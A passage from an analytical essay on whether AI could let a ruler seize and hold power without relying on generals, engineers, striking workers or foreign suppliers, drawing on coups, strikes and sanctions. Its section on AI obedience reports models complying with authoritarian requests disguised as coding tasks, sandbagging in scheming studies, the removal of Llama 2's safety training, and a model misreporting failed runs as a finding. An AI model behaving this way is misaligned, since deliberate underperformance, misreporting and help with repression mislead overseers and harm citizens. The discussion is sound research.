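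q > T / 10

| Years until machines replace the insider (T) | Chance of success above which the insider acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | Never |

An army chief with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in a coup would stay loyal if the job seemed safe for ten years. The same chief would attempt one if the ruler announced a plan to automate the army within two years. A ruler who visibly automates the army to prevent a coup could therefore provoke one.

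An announcement might also raise q, because soldiers usually want to join the winning side, and every officer would know from a public plan that all the others had the same reason to rebel. Plotters would also have a reason to hurry, because their chances would fall as the machines arrived.

Because the example ignores punishment, it probably overstates how willing insiders are to rebel. If a failed plotter loses 5 instead of getting nothing, an insider with two years left needs a 47 per cent chance of success to make plotting worthwhile, up from 20 per cent.

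The risk of announcing automation plans also depends on whether the people who would lose their jobs could carry out a coup. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. That matches the short deadline in the example, but few clerks could seize a state. A ruler could therefore automate the tax office openly and still have good reason to keep plans for the army secret.

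Rulers have provoked their armies before by creating human replacements for them. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a separate presidential guard in the 1960s. Regular officers resented it, which was one of their reasons for overthrowing him in February 1966. The Ottoman sultan Selim III created a modern army alongside the Janissaries, the empire's old infantry corps, and lost the throne in 1807 when the Janissaries and their allies rebelled.

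Hitler did the opposite in 1934, winning over the generals by killing the leaders of the rival stormtroopers. That sped up consolidation, but only because he was willing to keep the army.

### How a ruler could avoid provoking a coup

A ruler could keep the plan secret, or at least keep insiders unsure about it. In the example, an insider who thinks he is equally likely to keep his job for two years or ten expects six years on average, so he would need a 60 per cent chance of success to act. Secrecy seems feasible for a few thousand drones, but much less so for a robot army.

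Secrecy also has a drawback. Svolik argues that allies are more likely to start unnecessary confrontations when they misread what the ruler is doing. Regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council reduce this risk, because members can see whether the ruler is keeping to the bargain. A ruler who hides a drone factory from the council loses some of this protection. The generals might hear about the factory anyway and fear it even if the ruler only meant to export the drones.

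Money could also keep insiders loyal. If the insider with two years left expects a pension worth 4, staying loyal is worth 6, and the threshold rises from 20 to 60 per cent. But the ruler will have little reason to pay once machines have replaced the insiders. If the insider sees a one in four chance of getting the pension, its expected value is 1, and the threshold rises only to 30 per cent. The ruler could pay in advance, but a general who has been paid and still commands troops could stage a coup anyway.

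*Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, by Meng and Paine, offers some evidence about when insiders believe such promises. It argues that regimes founded by rebels tend to last because years of fighting together make power-sharing deals between the leader and the military commanders credible. The officers behind a quick coup have much less shared history. The evidence also concerns promises to share power, which differ from promises to look after people who no longer have any.

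The ruler's opponents can make offers too. Defections by allies have brought down regimes in countries including Guatemala and Hungary. In *How to Break an Autocrat's Coalition*, Gamboa (2026) argues that opponents can encourage allies to defect by making it worse to stay with the autocrat and easier to leave. For example, a credible amnesty might persuade an officer to defect if he expects to lose everything within two years by staying.

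A ruler could also replace the security forces gradually. Mahmud II, who became Ottoman sultan a year after Selim's fall, spent much of the next eighteen years winning over senior officers and building up a loyal artillery. When the Janissaries rebelled against a new army in 1826, the artillery shelled their barracks and Mahmud abolished the corps. A ruler with AI could similarly automate one unit at a time, starting with those whose commanders have the fewest allies. This could well succeed, and it might take far less than eighteen years. But a ruler who goes slowly to avoid frightening the generals would still face much of the delay that AI was supposed to remove.

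Monitoring insiders seems the most promising of these methods, because it could work with late-2026 systems. If AI exposed half of all plots before they started, the army chief's chance of success would fall from 30 to 15 per cent. That is below the 20 per cent threshold, so even an insider with only two years left would stay loyal. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* similarly argues that civilian officials could resist abuses only because politicians couldn't fully observe their work.

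China has tried something similar with civilian officials. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But the officials it monitored pressured local governments, which began to roll it back in 2019.

Zero Trust shows that software can find misconduct in records, though embezzlement usually leaves more of a trail than a conversation between two generals on a walk without their phones. It also shows that insiders can sometimes get rid of a system that works. A dictator who cared more about stopping plots than local governments cared about stopping corruption might have overruled the insiders, but an autocrat whose rule was still contested would have to do so while relying on the people under surveillance.

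### The engineers who run the system

A ruler who replaces officers and officials with AI still needs engineers to maintain it. Gunitsky and the security researcher Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guard that came to choose emperors. Few rulers could check the engineers' work, so the engineers could change which threats the system reports or whom the police arrest, and the ruler and close aides might not notice.

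In June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent troops towards Moscow, Vladimir Putin relied on the security services for information. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future revolt in which engineers have made a deal with the challenger. The engineers could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at the right moment, so the ruler would not know where the rebels were.

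Russia already treats its tech workers unusually well. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government deferred tech workers' conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. It couldn't know in advance which of them it would need, so it tried to keep them all. This shows that a government can depend on engineers in wartime, but not that engineers would use that dependence to overthrow a ruler. Unlike generals, they have no troops, so they would need an armed partner.

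Engineers may be harder to manage than generals. Gunitsky says dictators have usually preferred loyal, mediocre people to talented ones who might become rivals. McMahon and Slantchev disagree, arguing that a ruler does better to appoint competent officers and give them fewer resources. A ruler can ration an army's tanks and ammunition, but can't as easily restrict an engineer's access to a system the engineer has to repair.

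AI could reduce the number of engineers a ruler needs, because late-2026 systems already do much of the work of writing and testing software. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that AI systems will soon be fully autonomous. Until then, a few trusted engineers might be enough, but the ruler would depend more on each of them.

### Whether the AI would obey

A ruler can replace elites and security forces with AI only if the AI does what the ruler wants. *Law-Following AI* warns that government AI agents may follow unlawful orders more readily than human officials do, unless developers design them to obey the law. It calls agents without this design "AI henchmen".

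Some developers are trying to prevent this. In its 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

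It's unclear how well models follow such instructions. *The Dictatorship Eval* tested several leading models with authoritarian requests. Some refused when the request was direct, but all complied when it was hidden in code. A ruler might therefore get help with a purge by dividing it into ordinary-looking programming tasks, such as matching a list of names to a payroll. Human clerks have the same weakness, since they often see only a small part of what their office is doing.

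A model can also appear to cooperate while deliberately doing worse work, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave several models an arithmetic test and a document indicating that developers would remove a model's arithmetic skills if it scored high. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored worse than they could have.

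If a security ministry's AI held back in the same way when asked to help with repression, the ministry could lose useful work without knowing why. But Meinke and colleagues tested models on arithmetic, which involved nothing unethical. Their experiment shows that models can underperform on purpose, but it doesn't show that they would do so to obstruct a dictator.

A ruler could try to retrain the model. Open refusals are fairly easy to remove when the model's weights are available. In 2023, Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Newer models may be harder to change, but a ruler who had the weights could spend far more than that. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to withdraw its help if someone steals its weights, but not to resist retraining or shutdown.

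A ruler who never obtains a model's weights depends on the company that runs it. Forethought recommends that AI companies include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts and enforce those rules technically, so that a head of state could not remove the safeguards alone. This protection would be weaker if the ruler could seize the company's data centres or pressure its managers.

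Covert underperformance would be harder to train away, because the ruler would first have to notice it. A new regime would probably have few experts and little time to look for it. The regime could test the AI on questions officials already knew the answers to, or have a second model inspect its work, though that model might underperform for the same reasons.

The ruler could also choose a different model, such as one of the Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. These might be somewhat less capable than the best available system, but a ruler may well prefer one of them if the best system deliberately underperforms.

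## Whether strikes by essential workers would still matter

A ruler with obedient soldiers and obedient AI would still need people to run power stations, unload ships and repair phone networks. Soldiers can arrest an engineer who refuses to work, but the arrest doesn't restore power. Essential workers therefore have hold-up power, meaning a small group can stop a large system if the system needs the group's work and nobody else can take over quickly.

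The damage a strike does depends largely on how long the country can manage on stocks and how long the ruler needs to find and train replacements. If finding and training replacements takes longer than the stocks last, the country goes without for the difference, provided the strikers can hold out that long. Electricity is hard to store, so the country has almost no stock to draw on when a power station's control-room operators strike. If their replacements need 60 days of training, the blackout lasts about two months. Coal miners have much less leverage if the power stations already hold six months of coal.

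### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920, General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, tried to overthrow Germany's elected government. Their main force was a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men that the government had ordered to disband. In the early hours of 13 March, the defence minister asked senior commanders to defend the government, and all but two refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The cabinet fled at 6.15 that morning, and within ten minutes the brigade reached the Brandenburg Gate. Kapp declared himself chancellor.

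Before leaving, the president and the Social Democratic ministers had called a general strike. It began in Berlin on 14 March and spread across the country by the next day, and up to 12 million people took part. Berlin lost gas, water and electricity, newspapers stopped appearing, and military units could reach each other only by courier. Ministry clerks also stayed at home, so Kapp had few people to carry out his orders. He promised elections and threatened strikers with death, but they did not return to work. Kapp gave up on 17 March, and Lüttwitz resigned a day later after his commanders deserted him.

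Other things besides the strike helped defeat Kapp. Several well-known conservatives declined posts in his government, many senior officials waited to see who would win, and politicians in Berlin offered the plotters an amnesty. But the army had done nothing to stop the coup and many of its commanders sympathised with it, so it's hard to see how Kapp would have been defeated in four days without the strike.

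Hitler faced no general strike in 1933. About six million Germans were out of work, which made strikers easier to replace, and the police had already arrested many of the Communists who might have organised a strike.

### The Iranian oil strikes

Iran is better evidence than a strike by twelve million people that a small group can have hold-up power, because oil workers made up only 2.3 per cent of its 3.54 million workers, or 4.5 per cent including subcontractors' staff. In *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018), the historian Peyman Jafari argues that their strikes paralysed the Shah's government after months of mass demonstrations had failed to do so.

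The strikes began at the Tehran refinery on 8 September 1978, faded when officials made concessions, and resumed in mid-October. According to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*, 37,000 strikers, about 1 per cent of the workforce, cut oil output from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million and cost the government $60 million a day. The loss was about $1,600 per striker per day, so the government could have afforded almost any pay rise.

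It offered 22 per cent. Many strikers returned in November to collect the money and avoid dismissal, as UPI's *Iran strikers seize building* (1978) reported. But by then the oil workers were also demanding an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners, and in December they demanded that the Shah leave. A new slowdown immediately cut output by 2 million barrels a day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Iranians Start Work Stoppage* (1978).

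The government then tried force. Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* describes how workers in two oil towns had to work at bayonet point but still went on strike in mid-December. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 people quit. Time's *IRAN* reported that production then fell from 900,000 barrels a day to almost nothing in a week. The refineries shut, and people queued for up to twelve hours to buy kerosene. The army and the ministries ran short of fuel too.

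Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, set up a committee that persuaded some strikers to resume production for Iranian households. This let the opposition keep homes heated while the government went without its oil revenue. The Shah left in January 1979, and the monarchy fell on 11 February, five months after the first strike.

The strikes were one of several causes of the Shah's fall. He was also seriously ill, millions of people had marched, and soldiers were deserting. But in late September, US military intelligence still expected him to stay in power for another ten years.

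Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez survived a similar strike. In December 2002, managers and many workers at the state oil company walked out, and output collapsed. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them and ran the industry with loyal staff, retired workers and soldiers. The strike ended after two months, and production mostly recovered within a few more months. Unlike the Shah, Chávez had enough skilled people willing to do the work and an army that stayed loyal.

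The strikers in Berlin and Iran also had leaders whom people were ready to accept as a government. That gave the strikers something to hold out for and gave officers and officials someone to defect to. But these conditions don't guarantee success. Myanmar's junta has outlasted a large civil disobedience movement.

### How far AI could replace them in late 2026

AI would weaken strikes if it could do the strikers' jobs. Epoch AI tests whether models can do office work by giving them tasks that its own staff do and marking the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the available marks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

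A model that scores 82 per cent may have done less than 82 per cent of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher can catch such a mistake by reading the report, but in a control room it might cause a blackout before anyone noticed.

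But a ruler whose capital has no electricity would accept work that Epoch would reject. The models are improving quickly. The best score in October was 65 per cent, and Epoch had already dropped one charting task because a model usually did it well enough. The share of a set of real freelance projects that the best AI agent completed to a paying client's standard rose from 2.5 per cent to 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

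All these tests involve work at a computer, but many essential workers do manual work. In power grids, older software already does much of the routine work, such as adjusting the output of power stations every few seconds, and operators can switch many substations remotely. But crews still repair the lines and take over when the software fails. When hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours.

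Ports still rely on manual work. Rotterdam has moved containers with driverless vehicles since 1993, but at most ports dockworkers secure containers on the ships by hand. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. Phone networks would probably keep working longer without staff, because they route calls around many faults automatically. In a long blackout, though, someone has to take fuel to the masts' generators.

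A ruler who relies on AI would worry most about data centres, but these need few staff. Over 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, only three of which required significant manual work. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the interruptions, or roughly 327, to hardware. Even if each of these had permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the system would have lost only 16 per cent of its chips in eight weeks. A technicians' strike might therefore take months to do serious damage if the power and cooling kept working, though technicians willing to commit sabotage could do far more harm in an afternoon.

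### One task in twenty

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder argues that a few tasks only humans can do would not hold back an automated economy much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But if the people doing that one task went on strike, they could also stop the other nineteen.

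Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, five to each, and machines then take over 19 of the tasks. Let M be the output that the machines can support, as a multiple of the original output, and h the share of the 100 workers who do the remaining task. Then:

output = min(M, 20h)

With five of the 100 workers on the last task, h is 0.05 and output is the same as before. If the other 95 join them, h rises to 1 and output can rise twentyfold once there are enough machines. If the five strike before anyone else has learned the job, h falls to zero and output stops, no matter how many machines there are.

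Both arguments hold because they concern different lengths of time. Binder describes growth over years, during which people retrain and want the new jobs. A strike may be over in a week, and the strikers don't want the ruler to succeed.

If 100 workers each do a necessary task, any five of them can stop production. After automation replaces 95 of them, the remaining five are no more essential than before, but they are now the only group that can stop production. That makes it easier for the ruler to watch them or pay them well, and the 95 people without work are possible replacements. The five would have little power if their job took a week to learn, but a great deal if it took two years.

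Binder expects the last tasks to be automated by the time the machine economy has grown twentyfold, and after that nobody could stop it by striking. Until then, essential workers might become harder to replace. Binder thinks the rush to build robots could temporarily draw more people into factories, leaving fewer idle people to replace strikers.

### How a ruler could break a strike

A ruler could force strikers back to work, live off stockpiles, send in soldiers, or have AI guide untrained replacements. The times below are rough judgements.

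| Response | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Hours to bring people back, weeks to restore output | People can work badly on purpose |
| Stockpiles | At once, if they are already full | Someone has to deliver them |
| Soldiers | Days for driving and loading, months or years for highly skilled jobs | The ruler needs the soldiers elsewhere |
| Untrained people guided by AI | Days for routine work, weeks or months for repairs | Unfamiliar faults |

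AI would probably make coercion more effective. In the Iranian city of Ahwaz, oil staff chose their strike representatives by signing a list on the wall, so a single camera could have identified everyone who voted. The Shah's secret police had not expected the strikes to develop so quickly, and a system that read the workers' messages might have given them some warning. Software could also detect a go-slow by comparing a refinery's output with its expected output. The regime would still have to decide what to do with the people responsible, who may be the only ones who know how to run the refinery.

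A government with large stockpiles can outlast a long strike. Britain's government built up coal at power stations before the miners' strike of 1984–85, and the miners went back after a year without winning. Many oil-importing countries must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, which is longer than most families can live without wages. But fuel in a depot is of little use if the depot workers are also on strike. In December 1978, Iranians queued for fuel while strikers claimed that depots held enough for a year and blamed the government for not distributing it.

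Soldiers can take over simple jobs quickly, but highly skilled workers take much longer to replace. During Britain's fuel shortage of 2021, military drivers were delivering petrol less than two weeks after the queues began. When President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in August 1981, supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike kept more than half of flights running, but the government needed years to train enough replacements. A ruler might accept losing half a country's flights, since the rest are enough for most purposes, but losing half of a city's water supply would be more dangerous. A new ruler may also need the same soldiers to guard the capital.

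AI guidance is the newest of these responses and the hardest to judge. An AI that has read a power station's manuals could watch through a soldier's camera and explain which valve to turn. If that cut training from 60 days to 10, the blackout in the earlier example would last 10 days, still more than twice as long as the Kapp Putsch. The guidance would be least reliable when something broke in a way the manuals didn't cover, or when the strikers had taken the passwords with them. A head of state planning a self-coup could avoid much of this delay by training replacements in advance under the pretext of preparing for emergencies.

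A ruler could also bring in technicians from abroad, though they can leave when a country becomes dangerous. After the murder of an American oil executive near Ahwaz in December 1978, hundreds of US technicians left Iran on chartered planes when the Shah's government most needed them.

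## Sanctions and dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and parts

Foreign companies can also withdraw the services, parts and chips that a new ruler relies on. Some may choose to, while governments may force others to through sanctions or export controls (limits on what companies may sell abroad). As with a strike, the damage depends largely on how much the ruler has in stock and how soon the ruler can find a replacement.

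| Dependency | How soon a cut-off hurts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services and hosted AI models | Hours | They run on the supplier's computers |
| Satellite links | Hours or days | The supplier can block individual terminals |
| Spare parts | Months | Machines keep working until something wears out |
| Chips | Years | Installed chips keep working, but the ruler can't easily replace them or add more |

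New rulers are in most danger in their first few years, so a supply cut-off that takes five years to do damage may come too late to threaten their hold on power. One that does damage sooner is a bigger threat, unless the ruler can replace the supplier just as fast.

### Cloud services and hosted models

Cloud storage and software run in the provider's data centres, so the provider can cut off a customer remotely. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner backed by Russia's state oil company Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended services to Nayara within days. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It turned to an Indian email provider as a stopgap, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends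 Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

Nayara also sued, and Microsoft restored all services by the end of the month, just before the court hearing, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The refinery cut its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Losing access to ships seems to have hurt Nayara much more than losing email for a few days.

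Suppliers may also object to what a customer is doing. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported on 6 August that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

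But the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article, and it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to later Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft didn't act until about seven weeks after the article. Smith also acknowledges that the newspaper had information Microsoft couldn't get for itself, because Microsoft doesn't read its customers' content. A supplier may therefore not know that it is working for a secret police force until someone exposes the work.

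Companies can withdraw AI models just as easily. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and Fortune (2026) reports that it did so that night. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but the company considered the problem minor.

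The Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately notify a company that it needs an export licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had often used this power to block chip sales to particular buyers, but never so broadly. In late June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again and then lifted the controls, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

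A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access within hours and gone without it for almost three weeks. But Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so the ministry could have carried on with a somewhat worse one. A ruler can avoid this risk by running a downloadable model on computers at home, where nobody abroad can switch it off, though that still requires chips. The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones, but the gap seems to matter little for much of what a new regime needs, such as sorting messages or running a payroll.

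### Satellite links

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has never officially been on sale in Russia. Russian forces in Ukraine got terminals through third countries and registered them to front men (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to attack drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government responded with a whitelist that allowed only registered terminals to work in Ukraine. The software took about a day to write, according to a report in The Atlantic summarised by Babel.

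SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February 2026, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian battlefield communications collapsed within hours. US defence intelligence judged that the cut-off temporarily but significantly degraded Russia's military capabilities, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), a US government watchdog. Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometres, its first net gain since 2023.

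The loss of Starlink was only part of the reason Russia lost ground. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory After Cutting Off Russia’s Illegal Starlink* notes that Russian troops faced restrictions on the messaging app Telegram at the same time. It also quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky saying that the operation in the south had begun a month before the Starlink decision.

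Russia found a partial substitute within days. By 9 February, it was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front, according to an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister cited by OSW. An analyst in The Moscow Times (2026) expected a larger-scale solution to take about three months, possibly longer. Russia was also building Rassvet, its own version of Starlink. In September, Gutterman warned that faulty satellites and a lack of terminals could delay it by years (*Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*). But by November, Russia was using it for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Flynn (2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Getting that far took nine months, even though Russia has its own rockets and satellite makers, which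 most countries lack.

Even an ally can restrict these links. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones that relied on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. Officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) said the restriction came from the White House, though a senior US official denied that the president had requested it.

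A new ruler would probably need satellites less than an army at the front does, because police drones over a city can use the mobile phone network and ministries can use cables. Losing satellite links would matter more in remote areas, or if phone network workers were on strike.

### Spare parts

Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts to Russia in March 2022. That August, Reuters reported that Russian airlines had begun stripping some jets for parts to repair others. The shortage took about five months to become that serious, and the airlines still kept most of their planes flying. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters in service for decades after the United States stopped supplying parts in 1979.

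A ruler could strip robots for parts in the same way. This works well if the robots fail in different places, because one with a broken hand can supply a knee to another, but it doesn't help if the same joint fails in all of them.

Friendly countries can supply simple parts, though at higher prices. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, according to Bank of Finland research reported by Fortune (2025). The price per unit therefore doubled, and for tapered roller bearings it nearly quadrupled.

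### Russia's chip imports since 2022

Russia's attempts to get chips despite export controls are also well documented. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary chips for weapons and machinery, which are easier to find and hide than the processors that run advanced AI.

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) shows that direct EU exports of embargoed goods fell sharply and immediately. But intermediaries soon took over the trade. In 2022 Russia imported more than $740 million of chips from leading US makers, $570 million of it through Hong Kong and mainland China, according to customs data reported by Re: Russia (2023). Hong Kong doubled its chip exports to Russia that year to about $400 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Another $502 million of banned chips had arrived by July 2023, and Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) names Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as further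 hubs.

The Ukrainian organisation StateWatch traced over 7,600 shipments of chips from the Swiss company STMicroelectronics that passed through Hong Kong between March 2022 and February 2024. The shipments were worth $80.2 million in total, or about $10,500 each on average, and inspectors can easily miss a shipment that small. The company had made most of the chips in Malaysia, China and Morocco, so they were even harder for European officials to track.

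Estimates of Russia's lost imports differ. The KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research centre, finds that imports of goods critical to Russia's arms industry fell by more than half in value for an extended period. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost exports for two thirds of strategic products. Both could be right if the remaining third included the most valuable goods. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) also notes disagreement about the scale of imports, but reports several signs that chips were becoming more expensive and complicated to buy.

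Official figures can mislead too. Russian customs recorded about 37,000 imported Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. Russian companies dispute these figures. A 93 per cent fall in supply would be expected to push prices up sharply, but the declared value per processor barely changed, from about 11,700 roubles to 11,900. Importers may have stopped declaring most of the processors they brought in.

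There is more agreement about prices. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that Russia paid more for sanctioned goods even when it bought them from countries that had not imposed sanctions. According to a Moscow Times (2025) report on the same research, Chinese exporters raised prices of export-controlled goods by an average of 87 per cent for Russian buyers and 9 per cent for others between 2021 and 2024.

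*Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) estimates that Russia paid China a premium of about 300 per cent for critical goods in 2025. The KSE Institute measures the premium as the mark-up over what other importers pay, so Russia was paying about four times as much as they were. The premium across all of Russia's suppliers was considerably lower. On a fixed budget, an 87 per cent price rise cuts the quantity a buyer can afford by almost half, and a 300 per cent rise cuts it by three quarters.

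Sanctions have not stopped Russian arms production. US defence intelligence, quoted by the Special Inspector General, judges that Russia has almost certainly got round many of the constraints, partly with Chinese components, but that dependence on foreign components has held back production and modernisation.

### How long a stock of AI chips would last

A ruler who already had AI chips could keep using them for years. The Llama 3 training run gives a rough failure rate. Meta attributed 220 of the 419 interruptions to faulty chips or their memory. That is 1.3 per cent of the 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. If every fault were permanent and the ruler could get no replacements, the share of chips still working after t years would be:

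share working = 0.91ᵗ

About 75 per cent of the chips would still work after three years, and about 62 per cent after five. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair, although failures may become more common as chips age. If 3 per cent failed each year, 91 per cent would still work after three years.

Foreign rivals would keep buying new chips in the meantime. If a rival started with the same computing power as the ruler and doubled it every year, it would have almost eleven times as much as the ruler after three years. That gap would matter greatly in an arms race but less in a struggle with disloyal colonels, who are under the same sanctions. Exiles, however, could use the newest foreign models.

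The ruler's chips could also become more useful as software improves. Suppose each year's new downloadable models need half as much computation as the previous year's to do the same work. After three years, the surviving three quarters of the chips could do about six times as much work as the whole stock did at first. Even so, a stock large enough to monitor officers' phones might be too small to control a large robot force. Sanctions could therefore block the later stages of automation while barely delaying the first purge.

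Smuggling could add to a ruler's stock of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If a chip normally costs $30,000, then 10,000 chips cost $300 million, or $1.2 billion at four times the normal price, the mark-up Russia paid China. An oil-rich ruler could afford that, but many others couldn't.

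### Whether sanctions unseat rulers

Sanctions can also weaken a ruler by cutting off money. In *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005), Nikolay Marinov compared years with and without sanctions for leaders of 136 countries between 1947 and 1999. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, he found that sanctions raised a leader's risk of losing office by about 28 per cent.

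An autocrat with a constant 18 per cent yearly risk of losing power would then face a risk of 23 per cent, and the chance of lasting five years would fall from 37 to 27 per cent. This is a rough guide at best, because Marinov's sample includes democracies, and foreign governments may choose to sanction leaders who are already in trouble.

*Dealing with Tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010), a study of authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997, tried to correct for that choice. It found that sanctions made personalist dictators, whose regimes depend on one person more than on a party or an army, more likely to lose power, including through coups. In single-party and military regimes, sanctions had little effect on whether leaders kept power. Myanmar's generals, for example, have stayed in power despite sanctions.

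One explanation is that personalist dictators pay their supporters with foreign aid and taxes on trade, which sanctions reduce. Party and military regimes under sanctions raised other taxes and spent more on repression and buying support.

It's unclear what this implies for a ruler with AI. A ruler who used AI to remove powerful allies would become more like a personalist dictator, and so perhaps more vulnerable to sanctions. But a ruler with fewer human supporters would have fewer people to pay. Such a ruler might depend on foreign parts instead of patronage money, and data that end in 1997 can't show how dangerous that dependence would be.

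### Which rulers foreign suppliers could stop

Foreign suppliers have the most power over a ruler who seizes a small country with no chip industry, satellites or large cloud companies of its own. This ruler would also have to import humanoid robots, nearly all of them from China.

Suppliers would have to act together, however, and governments often disagree about whether to accept a new regime. One willing seller can undo much of a boycott. A self-coup also provides no obvious moment to start one, and the ruler can stockpile beforehand. But a regime that relies on one friendly supplier is exposed if that supplier raises its prices, as Chinese exporters did for Russia, or asks for political favours.

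The argument is much weaker for the United States. Someone who seized power there would control the government that ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models, and could threaten to cut off other countries. But American companies depend on Taiwan to make most of their advanced chips, and on China for most of the rare-earth magnets in electric motors. China restricted exports of these magnets in April 2025. Within weeks, Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and in May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

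A ruler who seized China would have the robot factories and the magnets, as well as Chinese AI models and satellites. China still can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models, even though the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022.

Both countries also have enough chips that a cut-off would take years to do much damage. Their suppliers would suffer too, and some would find it very hard to take part. Taiwan, for instance, would have to refuse chips to the country it relies on for its defence.

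## Mistakes in automated targeting and the backlash they cause

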